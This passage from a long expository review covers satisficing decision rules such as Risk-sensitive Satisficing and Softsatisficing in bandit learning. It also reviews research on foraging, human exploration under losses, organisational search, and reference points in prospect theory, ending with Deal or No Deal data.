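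Shinriki and colleagues call this Bayesian-like rather than truly Bayesian. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the strength of the prior belief is fixed in advance, and results from one machine do not change the estimate for an unrelated one. A target is also a poor basis for a belief, since an animal that needs more food has no reason to expect more from a patch it has hardly visited. The formula describes how RS ranks options but gives the learner no good reason to believe the estimates.

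The rule makes the estimate for an abandoned option drift back towards the target. Shinriki and colleagues simulated two machines that paid 20 and 80 per cent of the time, with a target of 0.6. The learner alternated between them for 100 trials and then chose freely. After the alternating trials, the worse machine's estimate should be about 0.4, halfway between its mean and the target. If the learner then abandons that machine, by trial 1,000 it accounts for 5 per cent of all trials and its estimate has risen to about 0.58.

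Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting" because the learner keeps all its data but gives them less weight. They compared it with two models that discard old evidence and with ordinary Bayesian learning. Estimates also return to a default value in the first two, but in ordinary Bayesian learning the estimate for an abandoned option does not change.

The drift does not affect what RS chooses. In its original form, n(E − R), the score of an abandoned option stays the same until the learner tries it again, and both forms always lead to the same choice. The worse machine's estimate approaches 0.6 but never reaches it, while the better machine's estimate is well above 0.6. An experimenter could not tell from a learner's choices between these machines alone whether the estimates were drifting.

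By contrast, drift does affect choices in some of the models of human decisions in *Stochastic satisficing account of confidence in uncertain value-based decisions*. In these models, the value of the unchosen option drifts towards a threshold after every trial, so someone with a high threshold switches often.

Shinriki and colleagues suggest changing only an animal's aspiration level, for example by depriving it of food, and seeing how it revalues an option it has given up. Under RS, the value should approach the new target, whereas under the models with real forgetting it should return to a default that does not depend on the target. Their simulation could not show this difference because they set the target and all the defaults to 0.6. The experiment would need a measure of value other than a simple choice between the same options. It would also have to control the number of trials, since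 the drift in RS depends on trials of other options, not on time.

### Targets that no option can meet

If every option's true mean is below the target, all the scores keep falling. The learner tries the option with the highest score, which lowers that score, and then moves on to another, so the scores stay close together as they fall. For the scores to remain equal, n(R − E) must be the same for every option, so each option's share of the trials is proportional to 1/(R − E).

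The next table shows the long-run shares for machines that pay 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time.

| Aspiration level | 80% machine | 50% machine | 20% machine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 41% | 32% | 27% | 0.54 |

Choosing at random would give an average of 0.50. The learner still chooses the best machine on most trials when the target is just out of reach, but a very high target makes the machines look almost equally bad. With any unattainable target, the learner keeps exploring and its regret grows in proportion to the number of trials.

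In the doctoral thesis *Softsatisficing*, Kamiya (2022) simulated RS with nine machines that paid out between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. After 1,000 trials, regret was about twice as high with an unattainable target of 1 as with a target of 0.5, which five of the machines met or exceeded. The learner chose the best machine about equally often with both targets, so the extra regret came from worse choices on the other trials.

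For a learner that would settle for the best available option, exploring for ever is wasteful. Shinriki and colleagues therefore added a procedure that lowers the target as evidence accumulates. It begins with the option that has the highest mean so far, the leader, and asks of each rival how strongly the results count against its being better. The measure is

t = e^(−nD),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the rival. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how badly the leader's mean would account for the rival's results. The value of t is close to 1 when there is little evidence against the rival and close to 0 when there is a lot. The procedure then calculates a target for each rival,

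leader's mean + t/(1 − t) × (leader's mean − rival's mean),

and uses the highest of these, unless the original target is lower.

Suppose the original target is 1, the leader has a mean of 0.6 and its only rival has a mean of 0.4 after 10 trials. D is about 0.081, so t is 0.44 and the new target is 0.76. If the means stay the same, the learner tries the rival again once it has tried the leader 23 times. If the rival still has a mean of 0.4 after 50 trials, t is 0.017 and the target falls to about 0.604. The learner never rules the rival out, but it now returns to it only after about 2,900 trials of the leader.

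In 1,000 simulations with eight machines, ordinary RS did badly with a fixed target of 1, while adjusted RS had much lower regret. It also had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing method that uses confidence bounds, both with that target and with a target between the mean rewards of the two best machines. Shinriki and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a leading method for maximising reward, as a baseline, but did not claim that RS outperforms it.

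They have no proof that the adjustment is the best possible, and the earlier guarantee of finite regret does not cover it. The adjustment also suits only a target that is a guess about what the environment offers, not a survival requirement.

### Softsatisficing

RS always makes the same choice in the same situation, except when scores are tied, so it is hard to compare with the variable behaviour of people and animals. Kato, Kohno and Takahashi (2021), in *Simulation study of Stochastic Risk-sensitive Satisificing policy*, had already given this fixed behaviour as an obstacle to analysing and applying the rule. Kamiya's solution was Softsatisficing, which turns the long-run shares into probabilities. If no option meets the target, the probability of choosing option i is

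(1/(R − Eᵢ)) / Σⱼ(1/(R − Eⱼ)),

where the sum covers all the options. If an option does meet the target, the learner chooses it every time.

Shinriki and colleagues write the formula with exponentials of −log(R − E), which is equivalent because exp(−log(R − E)) = 1/(R − E). Kamiya derives it in the same way. The formula works only when every mean is below the target, so satisfactory options need a separate rule.

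Softsatisficing does not use the number of trials. With a target of 0.7 and means of 0.6 and 0.4, the two values of 1/(R − E) are 10 and 3.3, so it chooses the better option 75 per cent of the time. RS chooses the worse option in this case because the learner has so far chosen the better option in seven of nine trials, or 78 per cent, slightly more than its long-run share.

Over many trials the two rules behave alike, and in Kamiya's simulations they had similar regret except near the start. But on any one trial, Softsatisficing responds only to the means and the target, while RS also responds to unfamiliarity. If people preferred the less familiar of two options with equal means, that would be evidence against Softsatisficing as a description of their choices.

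### Changing rewards and larger problems

The guarantees for RS assume that the options never change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) examines how satisficing methods perform when the options do change. A learner that knew when each change occurred could restart each time and keep its regret roughly proportional to the number of changes. In practice, the learner has to detect the changes from the rewards.

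RS is slow to do this after a long period of success, and the delay grows with the length of that period. Suppose a learner with a target of 0.6 has tried a machine 1,000 times and won on 80 per cent of trials, which gives the machine a score of 200. If the win rate suddenly drops to 40 per cent, the score falls by an average of 0.2 per trial, so the learner will keep choosing the machine for about another 1,000 trials.

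*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) presents RS², a version of the rule for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the value of actions in many different situations. Counting trials is of little use there because the learner may never meet exactly the same situation twice. RS² instead estimates how often the learner has chosen each action in similar situations, and multiplies the old counts by 0.9 at each step so that older trials count for less.

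In RS², the designer sets one overall target, and the learner uses it to work out a target for each situation. If the overall target is 200 and recent attempts have averaged 150, the learner is a quarter short of the target. It therefore gives a weight of one quarter to the overall target and three quarters to the value of the best action it knows for the situation. If that value is 160, the situation's target is 170. When recent attempts reach the overall target, the situation's target falls to the value of the best known action, and the learner explores less.

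Tsuboya and colleagues tested RS² on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on finding a single reward in a branching maze. RS² outperformed a standard deep-learning method on the pole task and on the harder version of the maze task, whether or not the standard method included a bonus for visiting new situations.

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner receives information before each choice, such as details about a reader before it recommends an article. In *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) used a neural network to estimate rewards from this information, and estimated familiarity from earlier choices in similar contexts. Their method, NeuralRS, had lower regret than competing methods on artificial data and on sensor readings from the space shuttle. They had tried several ways of estimating familiarity and used the best one for NeuralRS,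 which may have biased the comparison in its favor.

### Does RS describe foraging?

Shinriki and colleagues write that the switch in RS is consistent with studies of risk-sensitive foraging. They cite an earlier article by Kamiya and Takahashi that presents RS and Softsatisficing as models of such foraging. But the studies they mention concern outcome risk, while RS responds to unfamiliarity and Softsatisficing responds to neither.

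RS and the energy budget rule can predict opposite choices in the earlier example, where both patches average 10 units. The forager has visited the variable patch 400 times and the constant one once. If it needs 15 units per visit, the RS scores are −2,000 for the variable patch and −5 for the constant one, so under RS it chooses the constant patch. If it needs 8, the scores are 800 and 2, and it chooses the variable patch. A forager that knew both patches and followed the energy budget rule would choose the variable patch when it needed 15 units and the constant one when it needed 8.

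In Caraco's experiments with juncos, familiarity could not have determined the choice in this way. Training had given each bird equal experience of both feeders, so the two feeders had equal RS scores whatever the bird's target.

Variance can still affect RS indirectly, through each learner's luck. Suppose a forager needs 8 units per visit and tries a patch that always gives 10 and another that gives 0 or 20 with equal chances. After one visit to each, the constant patch has a score of 2, and the variable patch has a score of either −8 or 12. If the variable patch's score is −8, the forager stays with the constant patch for ever, because the constant patch's score can only rise. If it is 12, the forager stays with the variable patch unless a run of bad luck brings that score below 2, in which case the forager moves to the constant patch for good. About 78 per cent of such foragers end up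 at the constant patch.

A learner that ignores variance can thus appear risk-averse when above its target. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* similarly describes foragers' sensitivity to variance as a possible result of their decision rules.

The same process does not produce risk-seeking below the target. If the forager needs 15 units, both scores fall by an average of 5 per visit, and in the long run it divides its visits about equally between the patches. RS can therefore reproduce only the risk-averse half of the energy budget rule, and it does not explain why Caraco's juncos preferred the variable feeder on the short ration. Softsatisficing does not explain this either, because it chooses two inadequate options with equal probability if their means are equal.

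Nobody has yet shown that either rule fits the behaviour of real foragers. Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared RS with behavioural data, and Kamiya leaves to future work the question of whether Softsatisficing describes the decisions of people or animals. A suitable experiment would give an animal two feeders with the same mean and variance, but much more experience of one than the other. RS predicts that the animal will choose the less familiar feeder when its needs exceed what the feeders provide, and the more familiar one otherwise.

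## Whether people and firms search more when they fall short

Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017) ran an experiment much like this one with people in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*. They had 39 adults from in and around Princeton University play pairs of simulated slot machines. Every play added points in one half of the session and took points away in the other. One machine in each pair was better on average, but both had a standard deviation of 8 points, so neither had more outcome risk. The participants knew that the standard deviation never changed.

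The computer set the first four plays of each game. In half the games, participants had to play one machine once and the other three times, so they knew less about the first. They then had either one free choice or six. Anything they learned from the less familiar machine could help them later only if they had six, because a single choice ended the game.

Krueger and colleagues analysed the first free choice of the 34 participants who had done better than chance. They chose the unfamiliar machine more often with six choices left than with one, as we would expect if they were looking for information. They also chose it more often when they were losing points than when they were gaining them. This second difference was about the same whether they had one choice left or six, so losses made the unfamiliar machine more attractive without making people keener to learn about it.

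The evidence for this effect of losses is weak. Its p-value was 0.046 in a one-sided test, so it would not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. In a statistical model of the same choices, there was a 98.7 per cent probability that the bonus people gave the unfamiliar machine was larger for losses. But Krueger and colleagues found that the data supported a model with an extra bonus for losses over one without it by only about two to one.

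### Expecting too little from gains and too much from losses

Krueger and colleagues explain the preference by what people expect before they start. Suppose someone expects a typical play to win or lose about 35 points, and gives that expectation as much weight as one actual play. Since the machines usually gave or took more than this, the expectation is pessimistic about gains and optimistic about losses. The table shows this person's estimates when both machines have produced the same average result so far.

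| Average result so far | Estimate for machine played once | Estimate for machine played three times | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 47.5 | 53.75 | familiar |
| 40 | 37.5 | 38.75 | familiar |
| −40 | −37.5 | −38.75 | unfamiliar |
| −60 | −47.5 | −53.75 | unfamiliar |

The initial belief has more influence on the estimate for the machine with less evidence. It makes the unfamiliar machine look worse than the familiar one when the results are gains and better when they are losses, and the difference grows as the results move away from 35. People should therefore choose the unfamiliar machine more often when losses are around 60 than around 40, and more often when gains are around 40 than around 60.

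Uncertainty affected participants' choices more when the amounts were larger. Prospect theory predicts instead that it will matter most for small amounts, because the theory's value function bends most sharply near zero. The effect of size was statistically significant for losses but not for gains alone.

RS would produce the same four choices as in the table if the aspiration level were a gain of 35 points in one half of the session and a loss of 35 in the other. Nobody measured the participants' aspiration levels, so the match shows only that RS is compatible with the results. People also clearly chose the unfamiliar machine more often when more plays remained, which RS does not explain.

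Other experiments have had mixed results. Krueger and colleagues cite many studies in which people avoided options with unknown odds when facing gains and sought them when facing losses, but also two in which people learned from experience and showed no such difference. Danwitz's *Exploration in Domains with Gains or Losses* reports two online experiments in which players who could only win explored less than those who could only lose. Exploration also depended on whether a set of machines paid more or less than players expected from earlier sets, which suggests that zero was not their only reference point.

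### Switching more often under losses

A larger set of data shows how often people switch options, but not whether they switch to the less familiar one. Lejarraga, Hertwig and Gonzalez had already found that people who could sample gambles for free before choosing took about 25 to 29 per cent more samples when the outcomes were losses. Free sampling takes only time, so Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise*, studied what happens when each sample has a price.

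One analysis covered a tournament in which 198 people each faced 12 problems. In each problem, they chose 100 times between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one with two possible payoffs, and every choice counted towards their earnings. Sixty-three per cent of people switched between options more often when the payoffs were losses, 35 per cent switched more often when they were gains, and 2 per cent showed no difference. The average switching rate was higher for losses on 86 of the 100 trials. The gap was widest early on, shrank as people switched less, and had reversed by trial 62.

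Switching between options is a rough measure of exploration, because it counts someone as exploring even when they return to an option they have already tried 90 times and have little left to learn about. The two options also differed in risk, since only one had outcomes that varied. These results therefore support the claim that people switch more often when facing losses, but they cannot show that people prefer unfamiliar options.

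It is also hard to tell whether the minus sign or the low payoff made people switch more, since losses are by definition lower than gains. Lejarraga and Hertwig found that each predicted switching on its own. Average payoff added nothing to the prediction once they accounted for whether a problem involved gains or losses. When they accounted for average payoff first, the sign improved the prediction slightly, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

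Loss aversion does not seem to be why some people explored more under losses. In a separate set of problems that mixed gains and losses, they made the risky choice about as often as the others. When the safe option was a gain, for example, they gambled 49 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who explored more under gains. That difference is well within chance. Learning models with a loss aversion parameter also failed to reproduce the extra switching.

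Random noise in the brain could explain why people explore more when they face losses. The Weizmann Institute describes recordings from neurons in people trying either to win or to avoid losing. Signals that preceded a decision to explore were equally active in both cases, but activity in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, fluctuated more randomly when people faced losses. The researchers' modelling linked this noise to a stronger response to uncertainty. In the Princeton experiment, however, losses did not make people's choices more random, so noise alone would not explain why they favoured the unfamiliar machine.

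### Win-stay, lose-shift

The win-stay, lose-shift model fitted the tournament data best. Under this rule, people repeat an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. Lejarraga and Hertwig counted a result as good if it was at least as high as the one before, so losing 10 points after losing 20 was a win. In the version they fitted, people followed the rule only some of the time. On average, they started with a 63 per cent chance of switching after a worse result and a 42 per cent chance after an equal or better one, and both chances could change with practice.

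The model's Bayesian information criterion was 723, far better than the 1,195 of the best reinforcement-learning model. But part of this advantage may come from habit. By the end, people were switching on only about one trial in ten. Win-stay, lose-shift takes into account the option someone has just chosen, while the reinforcement-learning models had no term for a tendency to repeat choices. The rule also doesn't explain why losses should cause more switching, because subtracting 100 points from every payoff wouldn't change which outcomes count as wins or losses under the rule.

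Animals behave similarly. Houston and Rosenström cite experiments in which rats that got the good outcome from a variable option were very likely to choose it again, and others that found both halves of the pattern in monkeys and people. One study found the pattern in bonobos but not in chimpanzees, though its outcomes differed in the type of food.

Under the energy budget rule, by contrast, a bird that can change foods during the day may stay with the variable food after a loss and switch to the steady food after a gain. Bad luck leaves the bird further below its requirement, which gives it a reason to keep gambling. Suppose it needs 10 units and has 5, with four hours left and an average gain of one unit an hour, so it expects to reach 9. If it loses one unit in the next hour, its expected total falls to 7 and it should gamble again. If it gains 3 instead, its expected total rises to 11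 and it should switch to the steady food.

The bird in the model knows the odds, so bad luck changes only how much it still needs. A satisficer doesn't know them, so it takes a bad result as evidence that the option may not be good enough, and therefore as a reason to look elsewhere. Lejarraga and Hertwig accordingly describe win-stay, lose-shift as a kind of satisficing in which the aspiration level resets after every outcome.

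If the aspiration level stays fixed instead, this rule can produce both attitudes to outcome risk. Suppose one feeder always gives three seeds and another gives none or six with equal chances. An animal that wants at least two seeds always gets enough from the constant feeder, so once it arrives there it stays. An animal that wants at least four leaves the constant feeder after every visit, but it gets enough from the variable feeder half the time and so stays there for two visits on average. It therefore makes two thirds of its visits to the variable feeder. Caraco's two hungry juncos chose the variable feeder on 77 and 92 per cent of trials, a stronger preference than this rule can explain.

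Lejarraga and Hertwig suggest two reasons why losses might prompt more exploration. The first draws on Simon's hypothetical organism, which forages until it has enough food and then rests. If facing losses is like not having enough, people facing them would keep searching. The second is that people may use the minimax rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To use it, they have to find out how bad each option can get, and this may seem more urgent when the outcomes are losses. Lejarraga and Hertwig call both explanations speculative, and their data do not distinguish between them.

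### Searching near and far

A dissatisfied person choosing between two buttons can only switch to the other one. Most real problems offer many more alternatives, some close to what the person is already doing and some very different. In *Search on Rugged Landscapes* (2014), Stephan Billinger, Nils Stieglitz and Terry Schumacher studied this kind of search with a task based on the NK model. N is the number of choices that make up a solution, and K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 possible solutions. If K is zero, a person can improve each choice separately, but if K is high, changing one choice alters the value of many others, so a small improvement to one can make the whole solution worse.

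Participants made small changes to their current solution after a success, but gradually changed more of it at once after failures. Complexity affected their search only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded or failed. They also explored too much, giving up on small improvements while there were still some to find.

Failure therefore led people to less familiar solutions, as satisficing implies. These solutions were also riskier, because in such a task a solution that shares most of its parts with the current one usually has a similar value, while the value of a very different one is hard to predict. The experiment cannot show whether people were attracted by the unfamiliarity, by the risk, or wanted to get away from what had failed. In a later experiment, *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*, Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021) treated whether to keep searching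 and where to search as separate decisions. A person who falls short may search more without searching further from the current solution.

### How firms search

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that a firm starts looking for a better course of action when its performance falls below its aspiration level, rather than looking constantly for the best one. It stops when it finds something that restores performance or when it lowers its aspirations. They called this problemistic search.

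Such search begins close to the problem. A company with falling sales first examines its sales department and considers small changes to its current methods. It looks at more distant alternatives or other parts of the organisation only if these fail. The first response to a shortfall may therefore be conservative, and a researcher who measures only radical change could miss it.

Cyert and March also argued that successful firms may search because they have organisational slack, which is money, staff and time beyond what a firm needs to keep going. A firm with plenty of slack can run experiments that have no urgent purpose. Good performance therefore removes the motive to search for a way out of a shortfall but can give a firm the resources to experiment, and the two effects may partly cancel out.

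To test the theory, researchers have to decide what counts as search. An inquiry into why costs are rising is search, but it adds little outcome risk. Research spending goes toward learning about unfamiliar products, and its results are uncertain. A new factory may carry a large outcome risk even if the firm has built ten like it. Firms that do more of one of these when they fall short may not do more of the others.

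In a 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders, Henrich Greve measured research spending and innovation launches separately, because research is a form of search, while launching an innovation also requires managers to accept the risk of putting it on the market. He compared each firm's return on assets with aspiration levels based on its own past returns and those of other shipbuilders. Firms that did well relative to these levels spent less on research and launched fewer innovations. Firms with more slack spent more on research, as Cyert and March had proposed.

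Research spending is an awkward measure of search, however, because researchers usually express it as a share of sales. A shipbuilder that spends 3 million on research and sells ships for 100 million has a research intensity of 3 per cent. If sales fall to 80 million and research spending stays the same, the intensity rises to 3.75 per cent, although nobody has decided to search more. Launches do not have this problem, but they can come several years after the decisions that led to them.

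### Bowman's paradox

In 1980, Edward Bowman compared companies within 85 American industries and found that, in most industries, companies with higher average returns on equity tended to have less variable returns. This became known as Bowman's paradox because investors generally expect a higher average return in exchange for more risk, so we might expect companies with more variable profits to earn more on average.

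Poor performance may lead firms to take risks. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas developed this idea in 1988 using prospect theory, with the median return in each industry as the reference point. Returns were more variable among firms further from the median in either direction, and the relation was steeper below it. Fiegenbaum and Thomas concluded that underperforming firms were risk-seeking and successful ones risk-averse.

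But a negative relation can appear even if no firm changes its behaviour. Joachim Henkel showed in 2009 that it can arise when profits are skewed, so that most years are steady but a few are very bad. Suppose the firms in an industry are identical, and each year each has a 90 per cent chance of a 12 per cent return and a 10 per cent chance of a 28 per cent loss. Each firm's true average return is then 8 per cent. The next table shows what a researcher would see after five years.

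| Bad years | Share of firms | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 12% | 0 points |
| One | 33% | 4% | 16 points |
| Two | 7% | −4% | 19.6 points |

Among firms that take the same risk and differ only in luck, those with the lowest returns also have the most variable ones, because a bad year both lowers a firm's average return and increases the spread. Henkel devised a way to separate this effect from a real relation between risk and return, and found that, on average, the effect accounted for most of the negative relation in company data. The rest could reflect risk-taking by firms in trouble.

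The pattern Fiegenbaum and Thomas found can also arise by chance, even without skewed profits. Suppose all firms have a true average return of 10 per cent, but annual returns have a standard deviation of 5 points in half of them and 20 points in the other half. Over five years, the volatile firms' averages will tend to fall much further from 10 per cent, both above and below. A firm that averages exactly 10 is four times as likely to be steady as volatile, while a firm that averages 0 or 20 is almost certainly volatile. Variability therefore falls as returns rise to the median and increases beyond it, even though no firm has changed how much risk it takes because of where it stands relative to the median.

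A better test measures risk before the results are known. In 1991, Philip Bromiley measured the uncertainty of a company's prospects by how much financial analysts' forecasts of its earnings disagreed. This measure avoids counting the same bad year as both low performance and high risk. He found that low performance was followed by greater uncertainty, which was followed by lower performance. This does not prove that managers chose to take more risk, because a company in difficulty may become harder to forecast even if it changes nothing.

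### When threatened organisations become rigid

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed almost the opposite in 1981. Under their threat-rigidity thesis, individuals, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and tighten control. Managers consider fewer alternatives and rely more on what they already know, while decisions move to the top of the organisation and budgets shrink. The organisation then falls back on its best-practised routines, which can work well if the threat is a familiar one but can be disastrous if conditions have changed too much for those routines to suit them.

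The two theories conflict less if we separate unfamiliarity from outcome risk. Threat rigidity is mainly a retreat to the familiar, and familiar actions can be very risky. A shipyard that is losing orders might borrow heavily to build another dock of the kind it has always used. This is rigid, because the shipyard has not considered anything new, but it is also a large gamble. Its narrow range of ideas would support Staw and colleagues, and the wide spread of its possible profits would support Fiegenbaum and Thomas.

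Other attempts at reconciliation are based on how serious the shortfall is. A company that has missed its profit target but is in no danger can survive a failed experiment, whereas one close to bankruptcy may not. March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers' attention shifts between the target and the danger of ruin, so a struggling firm may become bolder or more cautious depending on which its managers are focused on.

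Pino Audia and Greve tested a version of this idea in 2006, again with Japanese shipbuilders. They looked at factory expansion, which is risky in an industry with long slumps, and used firm size to measure the resources that protect a firm from failure. As performance fell further below the aspiration level, small firms expanded their factories less, but large firms did not. Size is an imperfect measure of safety, since large firms can also borrow more easily and may have governments willing to rescue them. Still, the results suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they averaged over firms that could survive a loss and firms that could not.

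## Where the reference point lies and how it moves

A struggling company can compare its results with last year's profit, its target or what it needs to avoid bankruptcy, and its choice may depend on which it uses. Individuals also have several possible reference points. Suppose an employee has never had a bonus, expects one of $600 this year and has set a goal of $700. The company offers either $500 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of paying $300 or $700. The $500 is a gain compared with the status quo of no bonus, but a loss compared with the expectation or the goal. The table shows what the 1992 value function predicts for each reference point, without probability weights.

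| Reference point | How the sure $500 counts | Gamble's certainty equivalent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (status quo) | $500 gain | $495 | sure amount |
| $600 (expectation) | $100 loss | $489 | sure amount |
| $700 (goal) | $200 shortfall | $518 | gamble |

Measured from zero, both results of the gamble are gains, where the curve is concave. Measured from $700, neither result is above the reference point, so only the convex part of the curve applies. Measured from $600, the gamble could end $100 above or $300 below, and loss aversion keeps the employee cautious even though the sure $500 is also a loss. But an employee who only wanted the best chance of getting at least $600 would gamble, because the sure amount is less than that.

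A researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the choice could explain either a risk-seeking or a risk-averse one. Markowitz admitted in 1952 that he had no formula for customary wealth, which he used as the reference point. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) note that six decades later reviewers still regarded locating the reference point as a key challenge for prospect theory.

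### Status quo, goals and expectations

Experimenters often assume that people's reference point is the status quo, which is the easiest to observe, but this assumption suits some situations badly. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, asks whether someone who runs a bicycle shop feels each bicycle sold as a loss. A lottery winner's wealth changes on the day of the draw, but the winner may take months to get used to it.

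In *Goals as reference points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argued that a goal divides outcomes into gains and losses, and that loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity apply around it. In one of their problems, Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. Sally sets a goal of 31, Trish sets a goal of 39, and both stop, exhausted, after 35. Sally is four above her goal and Trish is four below, so loss aversion implies that Trish's disappointment will be stronger than Sally's satisfaction, and respondents tended to agree.

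Diminishing sensitivity implies that progress matters more when the goal is close. *Savings subgoals and reference points* compares a goal of saving $3,000 for a used car with one of saving $60 a week for a year. Giving up $25 worth of lattes covers less than 1 per cent of the first goal and over 40 per cent of one week's $60. With the 1992 exponent, the $25 counts for about 65 per cent more towards the weekly goal than towards the car.

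These examples concern feelings and effort, but in 2009 the same three researchers tested risk-taking directly. They gave some people a specific, challenging goal and told others to do their best. Those with the specific goal took more risks in both negotiations and gambles, as we would expect if the goal made ordinary results look like losses.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what a person has recently come to expect. If they expect a gamble, the reference point is not one number but all the gamble's possible results, with their probabilities. The worth of an option is then

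E[x] + E[U(x − r)],

where E means the average, x is what the person gets, r is what they might have got according to their expectations, and U measures the gain or loss between the two.

Expectations can change the choice. Suppose U is a straight line on each side of zero, with losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains, and someone expects an even chance of $100 or nothing. If they keep the gamble, they will be $100 above one of their expected results a quarter of the time and $100 below it another quarter. The gamble is therefore worth its average payoff of 50, plus 25 for the gains, minus 56.25 for the losses, or 18.75. If they swap it for a sure $50, they will be $50 above one expected result and $50 below the other, which also comes to 18.75, so they are risk-neutral. But someone who expects a sure $50 values it at 50 and the gamble at only 18.75, so they refuse to gamble.

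*An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010) found in two experiments that people were almost risk-neutral when they compared a fixed gamble with a series of sure amounts, but clearly risk-averse when they compared a fixed sure amount with a series of gambles. They seem to have come to expect the fixed option. With a straight utility curve U, however, expecting a gamble can remove risk aversion but can't produce risk-seeking. To explain risk-seeking, the theory needs a curve that is convex for losses.

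### Which reference points people use

Baillon and colleagues estimated how many people use each of six possible reference points. They gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between two options. A third of the participants played one of their choices for real and won an average of 330 lei, more than half the average weekly salary.

One of the researchers' examples is a choice between a gamble with an even chance of 100 or nothing and a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of 75 and a 75 per cent chance of 25. The next table shows each rule's reference point for that choice and the estimated share of people who used the rule.

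| Rule | Reference point | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| The most a person can be sure of getting | 25 | 30% |
| All the possible results of the option itself | 0 or 100 for the first option, 25 or 75 for the second | 20% |
| The lower of the two options' best results | 75 | 10% |
| The option's own mean | 50 for the first option, 37.5 for the second | 6% |
| The single most likely result | 25 | 1% |

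The third rule is a version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. Its users were more likely than others to choose an option that was plainly worse than the alternative, so mistakes may account for some of the 20 per cent.

The second rule, which Baillon and colleagues call MaxMin, fits poorly with the reflection effect. When someone must choose between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, the most they can be sure of is a loss of $50. Relative to that reference point, the gamble is an even chance of gaining or losing $50, which a loss-averse person refuses. They would refuse the matching gamble over gains for the same reason. If nearly a third of people always used this rule, it would be hard to explain why large majorities gamble to avoid a sure loss. But every option in the Moldova experiment paid out money, so it cannot show which reference point people use when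 they might lose money.

Two people with the same reference point can still choose differently. In the bonus example, the second and fourth rules both make the sure $500 the reference point. Among the Moldovan participants, the median loss-aversion coefficient was 2.24 for users of the second rule, who would take the $500, and 0.50 for users of the fourth, who would gamble. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, link such differences to how people feel about the reference point. People who feel good about it are often loss-averse, while those who feel bad about it often give more weight to gains.

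The six rules predicted about 70 per cent of the choices the researchers had left out when fitting the model. That is about as well as anyone could expect, since participants who faced the same choice twice gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time. But the researchers did not test goals or earlier results as reference points. In *Reference Point Formation*, Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues compared the status quo with two other levels that an experimenter can control. The status quo was again the most common, followed by the earnings the experimenter told participants to expect, and then by their peers' expected average earnings.

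### After a win or a loss

In 1990, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles after a gain or a loss. Three of their problems show how the earlier result can change the choice.

| Earlier result | Gamble | Alternative | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | even chance of winning or losing $9 | no change | 70% |
| Lost $30 | even chance of winning or losing $9 | no change | 40% |
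| Lost $30 | one-third chance of winning $30 | $10 for certain | 60% |

Thaler and Johnson called the greater willingness to gamble after a gain the house-money effect, after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* explains that until the winnings run out, these gamblers see a loss as a reduction in their gain. Suppose someone who has just won $30 is offered a gamble to win or lose $9. Under the 1992 value function, if the $30 has become part of the reference point, losing $9 counts as a loss, and the gamble seems as bad as a sure loss of $2.10. If the reference point is still where it was before the win, the gamble ends with a gain of either $21 or $39 and seems less than 20 cents worse than keeping the $30. The old reference point makes the gamble almost acceptable, but doesn't explain why most people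 preferred it.

After losing $30, most people refused a $9 gamble but accepted one that could win back the whole $30. Thaler and Johnson called this the break-even effect. No single reference point explains both choices. If people still measured from where they were before the loss, the value curve would be convex throughout the range, and they should accept both gambles. If they had fully adjusted to the loss, they should refuse both. A chance to cancel the loss may remind people of where they started, whereas a gamble that leaves them behind either way does not.

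### Deal or No Deal

Much larger sums are at stake in the television game *Deal or No Deal*. The contestant picks one of 26 briefcases, each containing a different prize, and opens the others over as many as nine rounds. After each round, a "banker" offers a sure amount for the contestant's briefcase. The contestant can accept or continue, knowing which prizes remain. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the choices of 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The average prize was about €400,000 in the Dutch edition, €25,000 in the German and €100,000 in the American.

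They compared contestants who had been unlucky, lucky or neither. They called a contestant a loser if the average remaining prize would be in the lowest third for that round even after a favourable next pick, and a winner if it would be in the highest third even after an unfavourable one. They also ran a classroom version with Dutch students. The table shows how often each group accepted the banker's offer from the second round onwards.

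| Version | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Classroom, average prize about €40 | 3% | 21% | 19% |

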